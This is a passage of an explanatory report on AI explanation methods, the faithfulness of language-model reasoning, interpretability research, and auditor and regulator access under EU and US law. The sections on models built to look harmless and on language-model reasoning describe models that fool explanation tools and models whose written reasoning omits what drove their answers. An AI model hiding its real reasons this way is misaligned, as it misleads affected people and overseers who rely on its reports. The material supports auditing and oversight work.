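| Income only | 0.40 |
| Debt only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.10 |

For "income only", the software keeps the applicant's income, fills in many other people's debts one after another, and averages the results. The SHAP value of input j is then

φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ],

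where d is the number of inputs, v is the average output from the table, and the sum runs over every group J of inputs that leaves out j. The second bracket is the change in the output when j joins the group. The first is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in J come before j. With two inputs there are only two orders, and each has a weight of one half.

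| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30 |
| Debt first | 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20 | 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | −0.15 | −0.25 |

The two values sum to −0.40, so SHAP accounts for the whole fall. With the 20 inputs of the bank's model, each SHAP value would be an average over 524,288 groups, so software usually estimates it or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

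### What a SHAP value hides

In the example, low income alone lowers the probability by 0.10 and high debt alone by 0.20, but together they lower it by 0.40. The extra 0.10 is an interaction, and SHAP splits it equally between the two inputs. A reader who sees only the final values can't tell that there is an interaction. For all three models below, this applicant's SHAP values are −0.15 for income and −0.25 for debt.

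| Model | Neither | Income only | Debt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| The model above | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Strong interaction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

An applicant who reads "debt: −0.25" may expect that with ordinary debts the probability would rise by 0.25, to 0.35. That is right for the first model. In the second and third models, replacing the applicant's debt with other people's gives an average probability of 0.40 and 0.50 respectively. In the third model, low income reduces the probability only if debt is also high, yet income still gets a value of −0.15.

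This also happens with real data. While developing their explanation cards, Günther and colleagues trained a model of 100 small decision trees to predict heart disease. Among one patient's 50 closest matches, the SHAP value for age tended to be higher in older patients, so a doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. But when the researchers raised only the patient's age, the predicted risk fell. Age also affected the SHAP values of other inputs, probably including chest pain during exercise, and a plot for age alone can't show that.

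SHAP values can also be unstable. With a forest of 100 trees of unlimited depth, the SHAP values for age had opposite signs for similar patients of nearly the same age, so one patient's value was a poor guide to how the model treated other patients.

Data preparation also affects SHAP values. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, give the example of Ann, a 30-year-old whose loan application a model rejects. If the analyst replaces her exact age with the band "under 50" before running SHAP, the importance assigned to age falls, although the model and its decision stay the same. A lender that wants to avoid mentioning age could use bands and give a harmless-looking reason for doing so.

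Different methods can also give different explanations of the same decision. SHAP might rank debt as the main factor while a counterfactual includes only income, because a small rise in income would be enough for approval. Both can be correct, since SHAP compares the applicant with the average person and a counterfactual shows a small change that would lead to approval. The bank usually chooses which explanation the applicant sees.

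### Models built to look harmless

A dishonest company can design its model so that a particular explanation method gives misleading explanations. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built such models for SHAP and for LIME, which fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complex one around a single case. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) summarises their result as biased models with benign explanations.

The trick exploits how both methods query a model. They feed it many artificial files, such as one person's income combined with another's debts, and these often look unlike any real applicant's. A developer can train a detector to recognise them. The model then discriminates by race when it scores a real person, but uses some innocuous fact when the detector flags a file as artificial. Because the explanation mostly reflects the artificial files, it cites the innocuous fact.

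The result is six years old, and Slack's trick may not work against every later version of these methods. But Günther and colleagues' 2025 paper cites further attacks, including one on counterfactuals and one that develops a model so that its explanations always look harmless, as well as work showing that explanations are hard to audit afterwards. An innocent-looking SHAP chart from the company that built the model is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't discriminate, and the model's decisions about real people are better evidence.

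### What one explanation can establish

The same paper, which Günther and colleagues revised in November 2026, contains a more general result on what a reader can safely conclude about a model from an explanation of one decision. This result doesn't depend on anyone cheating.

The reader begins with some background knowledge, for example that the model is a decision tree. Learning the result for one applicant rules out every tree that would have given that applicant a different result. The explanation is informative if it also rules out some pattern of results for other people that was still possible after the reader learned the result.

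By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. Suppose the refused applicant has a sister with slightly lower debts and a higher income, and wants to know how the model would treat her. For any result the sister could get, some tree would produce it and still give the applicant the same SHAP values. The same is true of any finite list of other people, because a deep enough tree can treat each of them separately. Collecting any finite number of additional explanations doesn't help. A known limit on depth does, because a tree three questions deep, for example, can give only eight different results, so the SHAP values restrict the results it can give other people.

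What a counterfactual shows depends on whether the software found the smallest change that would alter the decision. If it did, every smaller change would have failed, which is useful to know even when the model is complex. If it found just some change that works, the reader learns the result for one other file and nothing certain about similar files. Practical software searches by rules of thumb, so it normally can't guarantee that the change it finds is the smallest.

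This standard is strict because it counts only what a reader can conclude with certainty. Banks don't choose trees at random from all the trees that could exist, and an engineer who has tested a model for months may reasonably draw probable conclusions from a SHAP chart. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations are useful for exploring data and finding bugs, and they leave conclusions that hold with high probability to future work. Their results also cover only tabular data, not text. But the refused applicant hasn't tested the model and doesn't know how complex it is, so the result applies almost fully to them. It also suggests that telling people more about the model along with the explanation would help.

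### Explanation Cards

The cards that Günther and colleagues proposed in 2026 do this by combining an ordinary explanation with tested statements about how far it extends. For a counterfactual, the statements cover three properties that people tend to assume. In the table, f is the model's score, t is the cut-off for approval, and x is the file that the counterfactual suggests.

| Property | What the applicant assumes | What must be true |
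|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Saving more than the suggested amount also works | f stays at or above t however far the fact in question rises above its value in x |
| Stability of the counterfactual | The advice still works if other facts change a little | The model approves every file within some range around x |
| Stability around the input | Similar people can follow the same advice | Within some range around the applicant's own file, the model refuses everyone now and would approve them after the same change |

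The card in the earlier German credit example covers all three. It states that saving more than the suggested 100 Deutschmarks also works. Its warnings about a checking account, a new job and more dependants concern the stability of the counterfactual. Housing and other loans, according to the card, make no difference. It also states that the model refuses similar applicants (those younger than 26.5, without a checking account and with savings below 100 Deutschmarks) for the same reason, and that the same advice applies to them.

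A second card shows that monotonicity can fail unexpectedly. A model predicted a low income for someone with a bachelor's degree who worked 25 hours a week. To get a favourable prediction, the card suggests a master's degree and 32 hours. The advice still holds if the person works more than 32 hours, but only if their education doesn't go beyond a master's degree. Someone who went on to a doctorate, expecting more education to help, could lose the favourable prediction.

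Both models were single decision trees, which makes the ranges easy to find. A tree reaches each result through a series of questions, such as "savings above 100 marks?", and the answers define a box of files that all get the same result. Günther and colleagues prove that either kind of stability makes a counterfactual informative in the sense of the 2025 paper, while monotonicity alone doesn't. Even a tiny box would be enough, so the card has to state the box's size.

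One SHAP card is designed for a doctor checking a prediction of heart disease. It plots the SHAP values of the patient's 50 closest matches, with two dotted lines showing the largest and smallest change in the prediction when age varies. If the lines are close together, the doctor can read the plot as roughly the effect of age on the prediction. For some models and patients the lines were far apart, and the card was useful only as a warning against reading the plot that way.

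The card is meant to shift responsibility from the reader to the provider. At present, an applicant who saves the money and fails again may be told that the explanation was true of the original file but was no guarantee about later applications. With a card, the provider would have to state in advance what can and can't be concluded from the explanation. The applicant could then quote that statement in a complaint, though the proposal doesn't cover who would be liable if the card were wrong.

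Günther and colleagues argue that cards could help companies comply with the AI Act. Article 13 requires providers to give deployers the information they need to interpret a system's output, which could include a card. The bank could then use the card to write the explanation that Article 86 entitles an affected person to request. This seems plausible, but the instructions for use required by Article 13 describe a product, while a card describes one decision, so the vendor would have to build software that writes a card for each applicant. That software could rely mostly on text templates. Article 13 doesn't require providers to measure stability, and the European standards that will add detail to it are still in development.

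The researchers haven't tested the cards with users. They leave to future work the questions of which conclusions people draw from explanations and whether cards prevent the wrong ones. An applicant might understand the German card but not the SHAP card, or might read the suggested action and skip the caveats. It is also unclear how well the method works on the models for which people need it most. The paper illustrates unstable counterfactuals with a forest of trees, but both of its counterfactual cards come from single trees. Refitting the model could also invalidate a card's guarantees.

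### Reasoning that language models write

A bank that used a language model to assess applications could simply paste the model's written reasoning into the refusal letter. But that text is another output of the same model and may not be faithful, the term researchers use for written reasoning that reflects what produced the answer.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example of an unfaithful explanation. When Claude added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add but not the one the network had used.

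Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness more systematically in 2025 by adding hints about the answer to questions. When models changed their answers to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. A lending model that behaved like this could base its decision on an applicant's postcode while the letter mentioned only their debts.

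*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) used another test on 16 models. The researchers removed one step of the written reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. They also tested whether the model could recover the answer from a single step. If a model depends on a chain of steps, most steps should be necessary and no single one sufficient. OpenAI's o4-mini came close to this on five of six tasks, where 74% to 88% of steps were necessary and at most 2% were sufficient. On medical questions, only 24% of its steps were necessary. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 54% of steps were necessary on school mathematics. For most of the general-purpose models, the steps made little difference to the answer, and the paper calls their reasoning "decorative".

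A written reasoning step can be true even if the model didn't need it to reach its answer. For example, deciding whether a film review is positive takes hardly any reasoning, so a model may reach the answer at once and then give good grounds for it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites the evaluator METR's argument that written reasoning may be highly informative even when it is unfaithful. This is most likely when a task is too hard for the model to solve without writing out steps, because some of the reasoning then has to happen in the text.

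Newer models need written reasoning less. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A bank that relies on a model's written reasoning to explain its decisions may therefore find those explanations less reliable after an upgrade, even if the decisions improve.

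### Looking inside language models

Researchers can also study a model's internal components. The smallest natural component is the neuron, a unit that computes a single number and adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that number, to the model's running state. For several years many researchers considered neurons too muddled to interpret, so they trained a second model to break the first one's activity into "features" that might be easier to read.

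*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) revisits the three main reasons for that view. Shone and Dunlap did the research in an Anthropic fellowship programme.

| Objection to studying neurons | What Shone and Dunlap found |
|---|---|
| One neuron fires on several unrelated inputs | In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once |
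| The way a model represents a concept changes between layers | A neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers |
| Facts are spread over many neurons | This is true, but the neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to the fact |

These results came from looking at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 fires on two seemingly unrelated kinds of text, about password cracking and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it pushes the model towards the word "John", which is the evangelist's name and part of the name of a password-cracking program, John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention John.

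Other papers from 2026 report similar results. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that tracing a model's behaviour takes no more neurons than trained features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in an open-weight model from the Qwen family. A second AI used these descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text is usually about something else. The researchers also acknowledge that some neurons mix meanings.

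Even if every neuron in a large model were perfectly clear, someone explaining one sentence from the model would have a great many neurons to read. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations while increasing prediction error by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same tolerance to 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that the number needed was about 20 times as high.

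The labels given to a model's features can also mislead. A May 2026 post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes features that all seem to mean "green", judging by the text that activates them and the words they promote, but that affect the model's behaviour differently. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader problem. Its title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain responses to human emotions. Similarly, several common AI explanation methods, including feature attribution, can yield plausible explanations of untrained networks, which can't have learned anything. An easy check is to run the method on an untrained network too. If the explanation looks just as convincing there, it deserves little trust.

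The most reliable claims about how a model works internally come from experiments that change part of the model. If researchers switch off a group of neurons and the model stops favouring one kind of applicant, they have good evidence that those neurons contributed to the preference. Changing a single neuron is seldom enough. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many before a model got a fact wrong. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

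None of these methods can yet fully explain a single decision to the person affected. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the visible part of a model's processing for a prompt of a few dozen words, and some of what they saw may have come from their tools. AI agents have since taken over part of that work. But Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand models completely to nearer-term uses, such as investigating why a model misbehaved. For now, a vendor that claims to have read the reasons for a loan refusal directly from a language model's internals would be claiming more than this research supports.

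### Do explanations improve decisions?

An accurate explanation may still not help the person who receives it. Most experiments find that explanations help people who act on a system's recommendations, such as loan officers, to accept good ones but not to overrule bad ones.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. They didn't help people catch errors, since participants overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them. Over 100 cars, people given explanations would accept three or four more correct assessments and catch slightly fewer errors, which is a net gain only because the AI was usually right.

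The same experiment tested a second kind of transparency. The AI combined two assessments, one based on photographs and one on the car's specifications, and some participants saw both. When the two agreed, people who saw them followed the AI more, although it was no more accurate in those cases. Seeing the two disagree did not change how much people followed the AI, even though disagreement was a warning sign.

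Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found even less benefit from explanations. They had 320 people predict someone's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while others also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. People who read neutral explanations followed the AI more often than those who saw the prediction alone, and much of the increase in the explanation groups seems to have come from cases where the AI was wrong. That last finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

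In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of questions right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence had risen by the end, but the explanation did not make them more accurate. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants, so this result is weak evidence by itself. It agrees with a meta-analysis that Mishra and colleagues cite, in which AI assistance improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further.

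Explanations have helped in some experiments. Marusich and colleagues mention one at an art festival in which explanations improved people's decisions about mushrooms. Mishra and colleagues cite another in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. They also cite research suggesting that what matters is whether people can check a claim for themselves. For example, a mushroom picker who is told that the AI's answer was based on the gills can examine them too.

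This may be why the same explanation can help the applicant more than the loan officer. The applicant can recognise a wrong debt figure, but the officer sees the same figure in the credit register and on the screen, and the explanation makes the refusal look well founded. These experiments tested members of the public on unfamiliar tasks, so experienced officers may do better. A bank could also ask officers to record their own judgment before they see the score. Such measures reduce overreliance, according to research that Mishra and colleagues review, but they take more effort, and a bank that bought the model to save time may not want the extra work.

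## What must auditors and regulators be allowed to see?

A vendor's explanation of its scoring model is weak evidence that the model treats applicants fairly, because a dishonest vendor can build a model whose explanations look harmless. Someone independent has to examine the model, and what they find depends partly on what the vendor must show them.

A regulator's power to inspect comes from statute, so a vendor must answer its questions even without having agreed to an inspection, and can be fined for false answers. A private auditor, such as an accounting firm or a research group, can see only what its contract with the vendor allows, unless a statute requires the vendor to give auditors access.

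The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. It requires a bank that relies on an outside technology service for a critical or important function to have a contract that lets the bank, an auditor it appoints and the bank's supervisor inspect the supplier. If the supplier runs a scoring model as an online service, the bank could probably use this right to send in an auditor. The right is less certain if the bank bought a copy of the software and runs it on its own computers.

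### The file behind a high-risk system

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents. For the loan-scoring model, the file would have to include:

- the model's general logic, what it optimises for, and the main design choices with the reasons for them;
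- where the training data came from, how the vendor selected, labelled and cleaned them, and what they cover;
- the test procedures and metrics, including any potentially discriminatory effects, with test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed;
- the expected accuracy overall and for the particular groups on which the vendor intends the bank to use it;
- the risk management system, the measures for human oversight and cybersecurity, and the plan for monitoring the model after sale;
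- the changes made to the model over its lifetime.

The file contains far more than the instructions for use that the bank receives. If the vendor tested the model on women and men separately and found a difference, the signed report belongs in the file. The vendor must keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market. Small companies may use a simplified form, and the 2026 amendments extended that option to somewhat larger ones.

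The vendor writes the file, so an inspector who reads nothing else relies on the vendor's account. For giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, the Act sets a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). The percentage for breaching the main duties is three times as high, so a vendor with something serious to hide might still gain by hiding it.

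### Logs

High-risk systems must also record events automatically while they run. The Act specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, the log must contain whatever is relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system, which gives the provider wide discretion. A scoring system's log that stored only the score and the date might comply, but it would not contain enough information to rerun an application.

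The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Banks keep them with the records that financial law requires. An employer that uses a recruitment tool may only have to meet the six-month minimum. A candidate who learns after eight months that several other women over 50 were also rejected may find that the logs are gone.

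### Self-assessment before sale

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment. For seven of the eight areas on the Annex III list, including credit, hiring and education, the provider does the assessment itself, and no outsider has to review it. The provider checks its quality management, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark.

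The provider of a listed biometric system, however, can assess itself only if it has fully applied European harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission has adopted in their place. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an organisation (often a private company) that a member state has authorised to assess products. If the police or the immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. High-risk AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that product law already requires, which often involves a notified body too.

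Notified bodies are the clearest European example of private examiners with a statutory right of access. When the EU AI Act requires a notified body to assess a system, that body receives the technical documentation and, if necessary for its task, full access to the training, validation and test data. If every other reasonable way of checking has failed, it can also request the trained model, including its parameters.

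No notified body reviews the loan-scoring model. The first outsider to read its file may be an official investigating a complaint, years after the bank began using the model.

### What an authority can demand

An equality body can obtain documentation about a bank's credit model through the market surveillance authority, which will normally be the financial supervisor. If the documentation doesn't show whether the model disadvantages women, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system.

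Article 74 gives the authority itself full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, as far as its task requires. This can include remote access through a programming interface. The authority can demand logs with a reasoned request. General product safety law also lets officials inspect without notice, buy a product under a false identity and reverse-engineer it.

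The authority may examine source code only if it shows that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and that testing based on the data and documentation has been exhausted or has proved insufficient. These conditions protect trade secrets and in most cases probably hinder the authority little, because the source code of a learned model mostly describes how to train and run it. The reasons the model refuses an application are in its parameters, and officials can often learn more by feeding it test applications.

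The Act expressly allows notified bodies to access trained parameters, but for market surveillance authorities it mentions only source code. A vendor could therefore refuse to give an authority the parameters, arguing that they aren't code. The authority could respond that its general product safety powers cover embedded software and technical data. It would probably win, but the dispute could delay an investigation by months.

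For listed uses such as credit scoring, there will be little to examine under these powers before December 2027, because no vendor has to write the file until then. Many older models will stay outside the Act even after that. But under the GDPR, data protection authorities can already demand all the personal data and other information they need from the bank, and enter its premises to reach its equipment.

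### The Commission and general-purpose models

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has the main power to inspect general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can request the technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline and mention the possible fines.

If the answers aren't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting the board of member state representatives. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to evaluate the model. These experts act under public authority, so the developer can't choose them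 or negotiate their terms. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Auditors who have not been appointed by anyone depend on the developer's consent. The voluntary code of practice helps them somewhat. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk promise to have qualified outside evaluators test those models. They also promise to give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions after release, including versions with fewer safeguards. There are exceptions, such as for a model as safe as one already assessed.

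### Confidentiality

Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act, including notified bodies and equality bodies, to protect trade secrets and source code. They must request only strictly necessary data, store it securely and delete it once it is no longer needed. These duties remove most of the case for refusing an inspection, because they are meant to keep the vendor's information from its competitors.

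They also mean that the public mostly has to trust the inspector's findings. If the financial supervisor examines the scoring model and closes the case, the refused applicant can't read the test reports to judge whether the supervisor checked thoroughly enough.

### Illinois requires audits

In the United States, by contrast, private auditors are gaining access before public inspectors. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, or on 7 July according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins a year later.

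The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) puts the audit duty on the same large frontier developers that California's SB 53 covers (more than 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in revenue). A company that first crosses these thresholds later has 90 days before it must start hiring an auditor every year. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports could come well after January 2028.

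The auditor checks whether the company complied with the section of the act on safety frameworks and transparency reports. That section requires the company to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to compare what the company promised with what it did, but doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe. A company with a modest framework could get a clean report by following it fully.

The company must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the act. The company may impose security rules, such as allowing reading only on its premises, banning copying and limiting note-taking. "Materials" clearly covers documents, but the act doesn't mention querying the model or interviewing staff. However, the act requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to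 enforce the framework. An auditor could hardly write that assessment from documents alone, and so would have a good argument for interviews.

Under the act, an auditor is independent if neither it nor the developer has a financial interest in the other and the developer doesn't make payment depend on the result. This rules out an auditor that owns shares in the developer. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether it rules out a firm that earns much of its income by selling safety tests to the same developer.

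The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the company substantially complied, with any material deviations and the reasons for them;
- the internal controls;
- the people involved in the audit and their conflicts of interest;
- the method and the kinds of information reviewed.

The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The company may redact on the same grounds as under California's law, such as trade secrets and national security, and must likewise justify the redactions.

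Illinois officials may see less than the auditor does. The company sends the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, and the act also allows redactions when they ask for access. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so the legislature seems to have expected officials to obtain some. But the act doesn't require a company to provide one, and the attorney general might have to sue to get it. In the EU, the regulator has a stronger right of access than the hired auditor, who usually has no such right.

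Skipping the audit can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Only the attorney general can sue.

### A profession that does not yet exist

The best-known objection to the Illinois law is that nobody is qualified to perform the audit it requires. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column first published in the Chicago Tribune, Bramwell (2026) says the statute "describes a profession that does not exist."

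The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have demonstrated competence. Accounting has such standards for auditing financial statements, and a client can check whether an auditor is licensed. There are no equally settled standards or licensing for judging a developer's controls against catastrophic risk, so two competent firms could examine the same company, apply different methods and disagree about whether it substantially complied.

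The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar complaint about the state's auditor registry bill. According to Citizen Portal, which reports on public meetings, the Chamber called the bill "premature" because the field has no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a registry without them would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI transparency laws, replied that business wouldn't work without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI.

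The comparison with accounting is weaker than it sounds. The accounting profession developed before the audit mandate, as New York began licensing public accountants in 1896, decades before federal law required companies that sold shares to the public to have their accounts audited. Financial auditors also apply accounting rules common to many companies, while an Illinois auditor measures each developer largely against the framework that developer wrote. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Arthur Andersen's collapse after it approved Enron's accounts as an example of how reputation disciplines auditors, but the firm collapsed only after investors had lost their money.

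A better reply is that the statute requires a compliance audit, which is a more familiar task than certifying that a model is safe. An auditor doesn't need to be an expert in everything, because experience hiring or contracting with frontier safety specialists counts toward competence, so an accounting firm could team up with a few researchers. Companies and auditors also have until 2028 to prepare, and a guaranteed customer gives firms a reason to enter the field.

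The objection seems right about the early reports, which will probably be uneven and hard to compare. It is a less convincing reason to wait, since few firms would build this expertise without clients. Illinois could have followed the EU code, which lets a signatory go without outside evaluators if it searched early and openly and found nobody qualified. The Illinois act has no such exception, so a company that can find only a mediocre auditor has to hire one.

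### California and Virginia prepare the auditors

California and Virginia have started with the auditors and left out the duty to be audited.

| Law | Enacted | What it does | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Requires annual audits of large frontier developers | 1 January 2028 for audits |
| California SB 813 | 9 September 2026 | Provides for criteria to designate expert auditors | In force from 1 January 2027; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
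| California AB 1405 | 9 September 2026 | Creates a registry and bans unregistered auditors from certain audits | 1 January 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | 2026 | Orders a study of licensing | No duties for companies |

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide who can become an "independent verification organization", an auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider each candidate's technical staff, conflicts of interest and freedom from the audited company's control. A designated auditor may charge the company it audits market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and write procedures for suspending auditors that misrepresent their work or fail to maintain their cybersecurity.

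Nobody has to use a designated auditor, and the law gives these auditors no right to see anything. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. A company's main incentive to use one may be the audit's value in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. That evidence could be worth the fee, and a company that wants it will have to show the auditor enough to produce a credible report.

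AB 1405 is stricter about who may conduct audits. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". SB 813 uses the same term for an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a purely technical test of a model's abilities may not count as one. Auditors must give the client a signed report. They can't negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, or take on an audit if they have a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

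This test is broader than the one in Illinois. A firm that depended on the developer for most of its income would have trouble passing it, even if the firm owned no shares in the developer. Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the registry. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the rules, since their own board already supervises them.

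Illinois's audit duty begins on the day California's criteria are due and a year before the registry has to open. Illinois doesn't require its auditors to appear on any state's list, so the first audits will probably go ahead without such a list.

Of the three states, Virginia is furthest from a working system. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing independent AI auditors and recommend a law. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. It advised on or testified about the Illinois and California laws, so it has an interest in presenting the three states' efforts as one movement.

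### The White House accord

The largest developers may have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. On 29 September 2026, six companies and President Trump signed an accord that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) adds that it leaves room for later federal legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

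The accord set no dates, but after a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced dates for all six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety team and engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when the company will introduce technical controls on its models |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for these controls |
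| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the AI labs' pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should monitor the alignment of models in critical areas and ensure that models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways."

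The quoted commitments don't specify what the auditor may examine, how its independence will be tested, or whether anyone outside the company will read the result. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 30 December that lets the auditor read a few policies, or one that gives the auditor full access to its models and staff. Outsiders won't know which it signed unless the company publishes the terms.

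The accord is unlikely to replace the Illinois audit. SB 315 lets a developer comply through an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document, but only one that requires independent audits about as strict as the state's or stricter. The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't meet that condition. The accord could still improve the Illinois audits, because a firm that starts work in January 2027 will have a year's experience when the state duty begins.

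### Bills in Congress

Two Senate bills take different approaches to who audits AI systems and what auditors can see. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make the federal government the examiner. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and give the department whatever it needed on request, which could include code, training data, model weights and architecture details. A developer that refused couldn't deploy the model and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Independent assessors could take part, but within the government's programme.

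The VET AI Act, from John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, relies on private auditors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write voluntary guidelines for internal and external checks of AI systems, and an advisory committee would recommend qualifications for auditors. The bill addresses the shortage of standards that critics of the Illinois law complain about, but it gives nobody a right of access, so companies would still decide whether to let an auditor in and how much to show. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would give officials more access than Illinois gives its auditors, but it would also concentrate very sensitive files in one department, making it an attractive target for spies.

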